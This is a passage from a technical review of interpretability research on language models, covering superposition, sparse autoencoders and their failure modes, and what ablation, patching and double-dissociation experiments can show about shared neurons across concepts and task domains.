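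### Six levels of claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature, which need different kinds of evidence:

| Level | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry information about the feature | Some decoder predicts it better than a guess made without the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A certain type of decoder can read it | The decoder reaches a stated accuracy |
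| 3. Identification | The researcher has found the feature's own direction | The direction matches the true one, apart from sign and scale |
| 4. Substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same with the reconstruction |
| 5. Causal use | The model uses the feature | Changing it alters behaviour through the proposed pathway |
| 6. Mechanism | The features explain the computation | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions |

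Evidence for one level does not always imply the levels below it. Finding that some of the same neurons respond to two concepts supports only level 1 for each concept. A claim of superposition requires evidence for level 2 for many features at once, and a claim about how much two features' directions overlap also requires evidence for level 3.

Level 2 can be easy to reach. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear probe can read whether any two inputs are both active in suitable random single-layer networks, if the layer is wide enough. A probe for "the text mentions both a judge and a cake" could therefore succeed on a network that never learned to combine them. Counting everything a probe can read would greatly overstate the number of features a network uses.

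### Compound words in Pythia

The early evidence from real language models comes from the 2023 study *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which found three polysemantic neurons whose combined activations identified the phrase "social security".

One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responded to "prime factors", among many other phrases. But when researchers searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on part of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those examples would have concluded that the neuron represents that German word fragment.

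Detecting a term from several neurons does not prove superposition, because each neuron might represent a simpler feature that makes up the term. In the study's example, a model could represent a living female soccer player with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe would need all three neurons to identify her, but each would have its own meaning. The "social security" neurons could similarly detect three properties that occur together only in that phrase. These neurons fired together, which rules out another alternative, that each neuron covers a different subset of the examples.

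The weights provide indirect evidence of superposition. In toy models, neurons in superposition tend to have large input weights and large negative offsets. The offset cancels weak interference, and the large weights keep the real signal strong enough to remain. The researchers multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its offset and found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to only one context, such as French text or code in the language Go. Superposition may therefore be much more common in some layers than in others.

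The study is good evidence that early layers spread phrases over polysemantic neurons. However, as Shi and colleagues point out, it was not designed to show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

### Evidence since 2023

Features are easiest to count in token embeddings. GPT-2 gives each of its 50,257 tokens a 768-dimensional vector, so the vectors cannot all be orthogonal. No two are identical, so a decoder can still identify each token from its embedding. If each token is a feature, this is superposition with about 65 features per dimension. Decoding is unusually easy here because only one token occupies a position at a time.

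Shi and colleagues discuss a 2025 study that used tokens to connect superposition to larger models making fewer errors. The overlap between random-looking directions in m dimensions, measured by squared cosine, averages 1/m, so errors from interference should fall in proportion to 1/m. The study fitted the loss of openly available language models to an inverse power of their width and got an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But it examined interference only in the output layer, and an exponent near 1 could have other causes.

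The evidence that networks also compute with superposed features is more mixed. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. A follow-up study found that the design had accidentally mixed the inputs into the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

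A third study removed the mixing and changed the training objective to penalise large errors more heavily. The network then used 5 to 7 neurons for each input, and each neuron for 10 to 12 inputs. With the usual squared error, it still handled half the inputs and dropped the others. So networks can learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the training objective as well as the number of neurons.

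### Polysemantic neurons with dimensions to spare

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance from random starting weights. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that some features will share a neuron even if there are more neurons than features.

Features can share a neuron by chance even when there are more neurons than features. Suppose training strengthens whichever neuron happens to respond most to a feature at the start, and there are 100 features and 1,000 neurons. The features form 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron. About five pairs will share a neuron, although at least 900 neurons remain unused. Penalties that favour sparse activations, or noise during training, can then preserve this overlap.

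If two such features have opposite signs on their shared neuron, a ReLU can separate them, as it does for f₁ − f₂. They would then overlap and be recoverable even in a layer with spare dimensions, so finding them would not show that the network had run out of dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes can only find features that someone has thought to name. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for directions without labels. They rebuild each activation vector h in two steps:

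z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

In the first step, each unit takes the dot product of h with its own row of U, adds an offset from b and replaces negative results with zero. In the second, each active unit adds its own direction, a column of D with length 1, multiplied by the unit's activation. The vector c is a fixed offset. Training adjusts U, b, D and c over many millions of tokens to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzᵢ

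The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every activation, so the autoencoder learns to use few units for each token. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Researchers then read the texts that activate each unit and try to describe what those texts have in common.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new version of a 2024 report from the AI company Anthropic, describes how the toy models and the difficulty of interpreting polysemantic neurons led researchers to use autoencoders. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, methods that return at most one direction per dimension, such as principal component analysis, cannot find them all. An autoencoder can, because it can have any number of units.

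The number of units in an autoencoder is not evidence of superposition, because it partly reflects the size chosen for the autoencoder. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for the model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million units, of which about 12 million were ever active. The method also assumes that features are single directions, that few are active at once and that one layer contains all of each feature, but it returns a dictionary even when these assumptions are false.

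### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether common scores for autoencoders depend on what the language model has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

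A language model wrote a description of each unit from the examples that activated it most strongly. The unit's score was based on how well the model could then use that description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the unit. In the largest Pythia, scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. The gap between trained and randomised models was larger in the smallest model.

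In the randomised models, units in every layer tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, the units' activations spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The description score did not reflect this difference because "fires on the word 'bank'" is as easy to verify as a description of something abstract.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure that is already in the text. If so, single-token units could accurately describe the random model. Even without training, each token has a consistent vector and there are more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens may well be in superposition. A good score therefore doesn't show that training produced the features or that the autoencoder invented them.

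The difference between trained and random transformers is clearer in chess. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders trained on a chess-playing transformer could rebuild the board from their units with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a random transformer. Linear probes still did better than the autoencoders, scoring 0.98. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare.

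### Autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. According to Shi and colleagues, these restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

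| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model predict activations from a description? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Can the best single unit detect a named concept? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can editing units change one fact without changing others? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

When a probe could use five units, the restricted versions scored 3 to 8 percent lower. Reconstructions from the version with slightly movable directions sometimes preserved the model's predictions as well as or better than those from the fully trained autoencoder.

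A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting vector and still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, because it can combine 0.8 of the starting vector with 0.6 of any vector at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The good results with completely frozen directions are stronger evidence that these scores hardly depend on learning the right directions. But the rest of the autoencoder was still trained in those experiments, and an encoder can learn to detect concepts whatever direction the decoder assigns to them.

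Some tests do distinguish learned directions from random ones. One uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers check whether editing a few units has the same effect on the answer as changing the names in the prompt. Autoencoders with frozen decoders did markedly worse than trained ones.

Researchers can check the directions an autoencoder finds by using simulated data, where the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 units. When all features were equally common, two popular types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of the true directions. When some features were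 much more common than others, recovery ranged from 7 to 43 percent. Good reconstruction therefore supports level 4 at most, and the directions an autoencoder finds depend on its design as well as on the data.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger autoencoders often replace one unit with several more specific ones. This may reveal real distinctions, but splitting can also lower the training loss when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a simulation in which the data formed two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 random units had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of penalties. A researcher who split "fairness" into 20 units and found that half were also active for "loyalty" would need to check whether the 20 units do different things in the model.

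Absorption is a subtler problem that affects features with more specific subtypes. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" along w₁ = (1, 0) and the word "short" along w₂ = (0, 1). The activation vector is (1, 1) for "short", which has both features, and (1, 0) for other words starting with S. An autoencoder with the correct directions needs two active units for "short", so its sparsity penalty, the sum of the activations, is 1 + 1 = 2. It could instead learn a "short" unit with the direction (1, 1)/√2 and an activation of √2. This also reconstructs (1, 1) exactly, but with a penalty of only about 1.41. The unit for words starting with S is then inactive on "short", although the feature is present.

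Absorption can therefore make features appear to overlap when they don't. The true directions in this example are orthogonal, but the autoencoder's directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, have a cosine of 0.71. Absorption can also hide overlap if researchers measure it by counting active units, because "short" no longer activates the general unit that other words starting with S activate.

The example is based on a real case in Gemma-2-2B. One unit detected most words starting with S but not "short", which activated a separate unit. Removing the "short" unit sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Across many autoencoders, the estimated rate of absorption for first letters reached about 35 percent. In another comparison, a design called Matryoshka, which trains the first units to reconstruct the activations without help from later ones, cut the rate from 49 to 5 percent.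 These figures cover only spelling, so they may not apply to moral concepts.

### Do the same features reappear?

Autoencoders trained from different random weights can learn different units. In the pair for Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of units matched. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* also reports that TopK autoencoders were less stable than those with the standard penalty, even at the same sparsity. By contrast, Shi and colleagues cite a comparison of two much smaller autoencoders for GPT-2 in which 94 percent of units had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7. Instability therefore depends on the autoencoder's size and design and on how researchers define a match.

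In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each unit was to reappear in another training run. The stable units carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable units had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but together they tended to occupy the same subspace, or set of dimensions, in each run.

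A rotation can have this effect. If two runs each find a pair of orthogonal directions that span the same plane, but one pair is rotated 45 degrees from the other, no cosine between the pairs exceeds 0.71, so none of the directions match at a threshold of 0.8. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data, where autoencoders recovered the correct subspace but not the individual features.

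A unit shared by "fairness" and "loyalty" is better evidence if it reappears in several runs. If only the subspace reappears, the researcher can still measure how much of each concept lies in it, but should not name its individual directions.

### The case for using autoencoders anyway

Few of the critics conclude that autoencoders are useless. Paulo and Belrose, who found the 30 percent match, recommend treating the units as a practical way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the model's features. Heap and colleagues consider the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend random networks as a routine control.

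An autoencoder's main advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to test. When the concept is known in advance, simpler methods usually work better. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison on 500 concepts in which supervised methods, such as probes and differences in means, detected the concepts more accurately than autoencoder units. In another comparison, probes trained on autoencoder units did worse on average than ordinary probes even when labels were scarce or wrong, the conditions in which a ready-made set of features should help most. A researcher interested in "fairness" should therefore start with a supervised direction and use an autoencoder to look for narrower features within it.

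The failures of autoencoders are also not evidence against superposition. Absorption occurs even with two orthogonal features in two dimensions, where there is no superposition, so the sparsity penalty causes it. A network could have many superposed features that autoencoders fail to find, and an autoencoder could learn a large dictionary from a network that has none.

### Geometry that superposition does not explain

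Real models such as GPT-2 arrange some features in meaningful ways. GPT-2, for example, represents the days of the week in order on a circle. This does not fit the simplest account of superposition, in which features overlap only because space is limited and it should not matter which ones overlap. Some researchers argue that such arrangements contain information that a list of features and their activations leaves out, and that the theory of superposition needs to be extended or replaced.

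The circle also shows how difficult it is to count features. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle occupy two dimensions, with a cosine of 0.62 between neighbouring days and negative cosines between days further apart. If only one day is present, a decoder can identify it by subtracting 0.62 from each dot product and applying a ReLU. The days are then seven overlapping but recoverable features in two dimensions, which meets the definition of superposition. But one could equally describe the circle as a single two-dimensional feature, "day of the week", which has all the dimensions it needs.

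Prieto and colleagues offer an explanation that still uses one-dimensional features. They produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated features, one for each month, because features that tend to occur together get similar directions. This account fits the fact that GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but can hardly calculate with them, answering only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months correctly. However, the correlations then mostly explain the circle, and the limited space explains only why the network uses them.

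### Concepts as curves

Some concepts, such as time, vary continuously. If a model represented a song's year along a straight line, a linear probe could read the year but could not produce a signal that is high for the 1970s and low both before and after. If the years lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions, a linear probe can produce that signal too.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses this idea to find such curves. An ordinary probe starts with a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's method also searches for the targets, which are smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well. It then finds the direction along which the activations change with each function. Together, the functions and directions trace the curve.

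Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The linear readouts roughly separated the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, they separated many of the states. Moving the activations along the time curve influenced the release year the model gave, so the model appears to use the curve.

Modell considers these curves compatible with superposition, which in this account means that the representations of different concepts add up:

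x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η

Here zᵢ is a concept's value, such as 1974, φᵢ gives the point on its curve, and η covers everything else. The older account is the special case in which every φᵢ is a straight line. The formula does not require the concepts to outnumber the dimensions, so evidence for it does not show that they do.

Autoencoders describe curves poorly because each unit has only one direction. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B reviewed by Shi and colleagues, the autoencoders covered each curve with far more units than the dimensions it occupied, and these units responded to different parts of the curve. Among the units for years, some responded to a decade and others to the last digit. Two units for neighbouring years may have similar directions and be active on the same texts because they describe adjacent parts of one concept. An overlap count would treat them as two concepts sharing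 neurons.

### Features stored in combination

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that networks also store how features combine. On this view, a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may represent a combination of the two, such as being fashionably late, rather than two unrelated features.

Claflin trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then added a second network that used the autoencoder's features to predict what the reconstruction missed. The second network had a linear part, which adds up weighted features, and a nonlinear part, which multiplies pairs of them. Adding it reduced the reconstruction error by 23 percent, and training both networks together reduced the error by 41 percent.

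Most of this improvement is weak evidence for stored combinations, because 95.5 percent of the correction in the first experiment was linear, and an autoencoder's own decoder also computes a weighted sum of features. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might learn these linear corrections. Only the products of features, which made up the other 4.5 percent, are specific to the hypothesis.

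Claflin also changed the activation of one unit found in the second network and measured the effect on formal, casual, emotional and neutral words. The effect on emotional words depended on whether they were formal (p = 0.027), as one would expect if the unit represented a combination of formality and emotion. But Claflin had chosen this unit from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to differences in these two properties, so the result needs replication with new texts and a unit chosen in advance.

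## Do interventions show whether the sharing matters?

A neuron can respond to both "fairness" and "loyalty" without affecting what the model writes about either. To find out whether shared neurons matter, researchers change those neurons' activations while the model runs and measure how its output changes. This is stronger evidence than an overlap count, but if the model gets worse at handling both concepts, there is still more than one possible explanation.

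### Ways to intervene

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with another value, and the result depends on that value. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural ("the keys"), 4 when it is singular ("the key") and 5 on average. Zero ablation removes all 6 units, although only the difference of 2 carries information about number. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 5, which removes the information but keeps the usual level. Activation patching copies the value from another input, here 4, so later layers receive evidence that the subject is singular. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn against zero ablation. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so the unusual value may disrupt the model even if the neuron is unimportant.

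Activation boosting sets neurons to values as high as those they reach on texts about a concept, and suppression sets them to low values. Steering takes a direction, such as one that Hsu and colleagues extracted for a psychological scale, and adds a multiple of it to the activation vector. If the directions for fairness and loyalty have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6, adding 5 times the fairness direction also raises the activation vector's dot product with the loyalty direction by 3.

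Patching each neuron separately takes one run of the model per neuron, which is impractical with a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is how fast the output score changes as a neuron's activation changes:

estimated effect = (original activation − alternative activation) × gradient

With activations of 6 and 4 and a gradient of 0.3, the estimate is (6 − 4) × 0.3 = 0.6. The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. If changing an activation by d instead changes the score by d − d²/4, the gradient at d = 0 is 1. For d = 2, the estimate is therefore 2, but the true effect is 1. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network rather than in the neuron itself. They add a term for this curvature, which would correct the example exactly.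 They also flag estimates for which the term is relatively large.

Attribution patching's errors can be substantial. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimated and true effects of connections between parts of a model. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the true effects and were typically about twice as large. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching to choose neurons, then test those neurons with a real intervention.

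### What damage to both concepts means

The two-neuron layer from earlier represents feature A along (1, 1)/√2 and feature B along (1, −1)/√2. When only A is present, with value √2, the activation vector is (1, 1). Silencing neuron 1 leaves (0, 1), and the readout of A falls by half, from √2 to 1/√2. When only B is present, with the same value, silencing neuron 1 changes the vector from (1, −1) to (0, −1), and the readout of B also falls by half. A researcher would correctly conclude that neuron 1 matters to both features, even though the features are orthogonal.

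Removing a direction instead of a neuron gives a different result. When both features are present, the vector is (2, 0). Subtracting its component along A's direction leaves (1, −1), so the readout of A is zero and the readout of B is still √2. If A and B used the same direction, this would have erased both:

| Intervention | A and B orthogonal | A and B on the same direction, (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
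| Silence neuron 1 | Both halved | Both halved |
| Remove A's direction | A erased, B intact | Both erased |

Silencing the neuron cannot distinguish the two cases, so joint damage is not evidence that the network represents two concepts alike.

When the two directions are partly aligned, with a cosine of c, removing A's direction lowers the readout along B's direction by a fraction c². That is 36 percent for a cosine of 0.6 but only 7 percent for 0.26, the average cosine that Reblitz-Richardson found between moral foundations. If the next layer reads B with a vector orthogonal to A's direction, the removal doesn't change its readout of B.

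### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with brain injuries. Davies (2010) explains in *Double Dissociation* that they treat joint impairment of two tasks as weak evidence of a shared system, because one injury can damage two separate systems that are close together in the brain. An injury that impairs task A and spares task B does not prove that the systems are separate either, since A may just be harder. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a double dissociation, in which damage at one site impairs A and spares B, while damage at another site does the reverse.

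A single system can still produce a similar pattern. Suppose mild damage leaves one patient with scores of 95 on A and 70 on B, while severe damage to the same system leaves another with 10 on A and 40 on B. The first patient does better on A than on B, and the second does the reverse, but the first outscores the second on both tasks, so the amount of damage explains the scores. To rule this out, one patient must outscore the other on A and score lower on B. With neurons, this means that intervening on the first set must harm A more than intervening on the second set does, and the reverse must hold for B.

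Even a double dissociation does not prove that two tasks use separate systems. If task A depends 80 percent on one component and 20 percent on another, and task B has the opposite proportions, damage to either component mainly affects one task, although both tasks use both components. Davies therefore treats reasoning from double dissociation as an inference to the best available explanation.

Artificial networks can show double dissociations without having separate modules. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a network that pronounced words via their meaning and had no separable components. Some damage impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones, and other damage did the reverse. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, argues that such results need careful interpretation because single neurons can act as modules in very small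 networks. But Bullinaria found that damage throughout a network without modules could still produce a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. Two sets of tasks could likewise dissociate in a language model because they differ in frequency or regularity.

Interventions on directions can also reveal a double dissociation that interventions on single neurons miss. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks and tried to separate two of them: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Their index of separation accounts for both selective and collateral damage. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the index was 0.00 for sets of neurons chosen by their selectivity and 0.08 for the best sets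 found by optimisation. It rose to 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a more general linear map. As in the two-neuron example, the tasks share neurons but use separable directions, here in trained networks.

For language models, the evidence from Saha and colleagues is less direct. They looked for one subspace in which sentences with the same grammar are close together and another in which sentences with the same meaning are. On a scale where 1 is complete separation, the subspaces they got by dividing up one model's neurons scored 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning, while those they got with a rotation scored 0.85 and 0.67. In this test, they did not remove either subspace to see what the model could no longer do.

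### Forty-six tasks in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues, is the largest search for double dissociations between neurons in language models. They tested whether tasks that rely on the same brain network in people also rely on the same neurons in a model. Their 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The six models come from four families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters.

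Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, the model has to say how Ali feels after winning a competition in one prompt and after losing it in the other. The researchers used only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. They applied attribution patching at the last token before the answer and kept the 0.1 percent of neurons that contributed most to the correct answer.

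Neuron overlap averaged 12.9 percent between tasks from the same domain and 3.0 percent between tasks from different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone recovered the four domains well, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another task, patched in the values those neurons would have had on the other version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

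| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain (points) | Accuracy drop on other domains' tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the averages because it has the most tasks. Its 20 tasks supply 20 × 19 = 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs, counting each direction separately. If the four domains had equal weight, the average within-domain drop would be 19.1 points. Many of the formal tasks are also close variants, such as adding two numbers and adding three, so one would expect them to share neurons.

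The design also tests whether damaging a domain's own neurons lowers performance on its tasks more than damaging other domains' neurons does. This comparison is needed to rule out the possibility that the interventions simply did different amounts of damage. Damaging a domain's own neurons caused the larger drop in all four domains, but the difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning, where performance fell 7.9 points with its own neurons damaged and 3.7 points with those of other domains damaged (p = 0.15).

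### How distinct are the neurons?

Han and colleagues describe the neurons for different domains as largely distinct. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index. Each set contains 0.1 percent of all MLP neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. For random sets of this size, the expected index is 0.001/(2 − 0.001), or about 0.05 percent. The overlap of 3.0 percent between domains is therefore about 60 times chance, and the overlap of 12.9 percent within domains is about 260 times chance.

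A Jaccard index of 3.0 percent means that two tasks share about 5.8 percent of their neurons. In the smallest model, where the index is 3.2 percent, two tasks share roughly 80 of 1,311 neurons, compared with one or two by chance. The neurons are "distinct" in the sense that most of them differ, but they overlap far more than they would if each task's neurons were selected independently. Two tasks from the same domain also differ in about 77 percent of their neurons, and some of that difference is presumably noise.

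As with the neurons shared across languages, a general pool could explain the overlap between tasks from different domains, but not the higher overlap between tasks from the same domain. If every task drew its neurons at random from the same 1.7 percent of the model, two tasks would overlap by 3.0 percent.

The contrast also depends on how many neurons count as important:

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Random sets | Between domains, as a multiple of chance |
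|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 96 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 60 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 4 |

At 5 percent of neurons, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap between them. Subtracting the chance level from both raises this ratio only to 1.5, so chance explains little of the weaker contrast. The most influential neurons are fairly specialised, and the many weaker ones are much less so. Ablation in Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern. Ablating 5 percent of neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points between them.

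### Could wording or answers explain the domains?

To test whether similar wording within domains could explain the shared neurons, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Grouping by neuron overlap recovered the domains with a score of 0.78. Grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39 with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of whole sentences, 0.12 with simple word counts, and 0.04 with the input embeddings of one of the models. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, with a standardised effect of 0.38 to 0.47 using the simpler measures but only 0.14 using sentence embeddings. Similarity of meaning may therefore account for a considerable part of the pattern.

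Another control was the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2. The model answered both versions correctly on 77 percent of the language pairs, but on only 3 to 9 percent of the pairs in the other domains. Overlap was 2.7 times higher within domains than between them, and the difference nearly disappeared when the language tasks were excluded. The prompts and the method alone therefore do not produce the four domains. But GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so its attribution scores on these tasks may be mostly noise. Noisy scores would hide overlap caused by wording as well as overlap caused by reasoning.

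Neither control rules out overlap caused by shared answers. A neuron that favours the digit 3 over the digit 1 could rank highly in every arithmetic task with such answers, even if it did no arithmetic. So could a neuron that favours "joyful" over "sad" in the emotion tasks. A task in which the model only has to repeat a number or an emotion word would show how many of the shared neurons favour particular answers.

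### Removing information or misleading the model

Patching in the activations for a different answer does more than a brain lesion, because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. Mean ablation is closer to a lesion, and in Qwen2.5-32B it did much less harm:

| Domain | Patching, drop within domain (points) | Mean ablation, drop within domain (points) | Mean ablation, drop on other domains' tasks (points) |
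|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The damage was still selective, which supports the main result. But the model solved most problems without the information in these neurons, so other neurons must also carry that information or be able to replace it. The 25.9 points therefore measure how easily changing the selected neurons causes errors more than how much the model depends on them.

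Han and colleagues also give an example of a double dissociation. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band would change if left in a hot car. After they silenced the language neurons, the physics in its answer was still correct but the grammar was not. Silencing the physical reasoning neurons had the opposite effect. The example illustrates the result but adds little evidence, because it is a single question and used zero ablation on 5 percent of all neurons, a level at which overlap between domains is much higher.

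### Neurons for the Big Five personality traits

Harada and Hamada used boosting and suppression to study closely related concepts. They gave language models the 60 statements of a questionnaire on the Big Five, a standard set of five broad personality traits, and asked which trait each statement describes. The experiment therefore concerns how models recognise traits, not the models' own personality.

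One study ranked the MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B by how well each picked out the statements for a personality trait. The top 10 percent for any two traits overlapped far less than random sets would, probably in part because the method ranks each trait against the others. The overlap also did not match how traits correlate in people. Agreeableness and conscientiousness tend to go together, but their neurons overlapped relatively little.

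Harada and Hamada tried to turn one trait into another by setting the neurons for the desired trait to the 99th percentile of their activations and those for the original trait to the 1st. In one middle layer, a linear probe then detected the desired trait in more than 80 percent of cases for some traits, with few changes to the other three. Boosting the desired trait's neurons alone was also precise. Suppressing the original trait's neurons alone mostly produced changes to other traits, probably because it weakens the original answer without favouring a particular replacement.

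The probe's success is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the neurons for separating these 60 statements by trait and trained the probe on the same task and statements. Boosting thousands of such neurons should push the activations towards the matching class, whether or not later layers use them.

The trait named in the model's own output was harder to control. The desired trait replaced the original in at most about half of cases, even though the researchers now changed neurons in every layer. Changing only the middle layer had almost no effect. Extraversion was the easiest trait to produce, while conscientiousness and open-mindedness hardly responded. Attempts to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced extraversion instead.

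Harada and Hamada suggest that this spillover comes from shared neurons, since extraversion had the highest overlap with the other traits. But even that overlap was below chance. The model might also tend to answer "extraversion" when its activations are disturbed. Boosting random sets of the same number of neurons would distinguish these explanations, but the study does not report this control.

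### Large interventions and unnatural activations

The conclusions about the Big Five traits are weaker because the intervention changed so many neurons. Harada and Hamada changed the top 30 percent of neurons for each trait, 300 times the share that Han and colleagues changed for each task. Two random sets of this size would share 30 percent of their neurons on average, so the low overlap in the top 10 percent does not show that the larger sets were separate. Boosting one trait and suppressing another can alter up to 60 percent of the ranked neurons.

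The combination of values is also unlikely to occur naturally. With 12 statements per trait, a neuron's 99th percentile is close to its highest value on any of them, and thousands of neurons probably never reach their highest values on the same statement. Given such a combination, the model may behave in ways that reveal little about how it processes ordinary text.

Even patching in natural values can create an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activation vectors for a class lie within 1 of the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is unnatural because it is about 1.41 from the origin. Han and colleagues' patches could have this problem too, since they replace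 a few neurons and leave the rest unchanged.

Grant and colleagues point out that an unnatural vector is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use. The output may then change as predicted for the wrong reason. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers have shown that this can happen when patching a subspace, but disagree about how common it is. The evidence is stronger when several methods agree, as they did for Han and colleagues, because zero, mean and patched values push the activations in different directions.

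### Different neurons with the same function

Two concepts can also share a function without sharing neurons. Suppose neuron 1 responds only to fairness and neuron 2 only to loyalty, but both have the output vector (1, 0). The overlap is zero, but both neurons add the same vector to the residual stream, so later layers receive the same input whichever one fires. The vector might represent moral approval, for example. A researcher could detect the shared function by comparing the neurons' output vectors or by checking whether boosting either neuron has the same effect.

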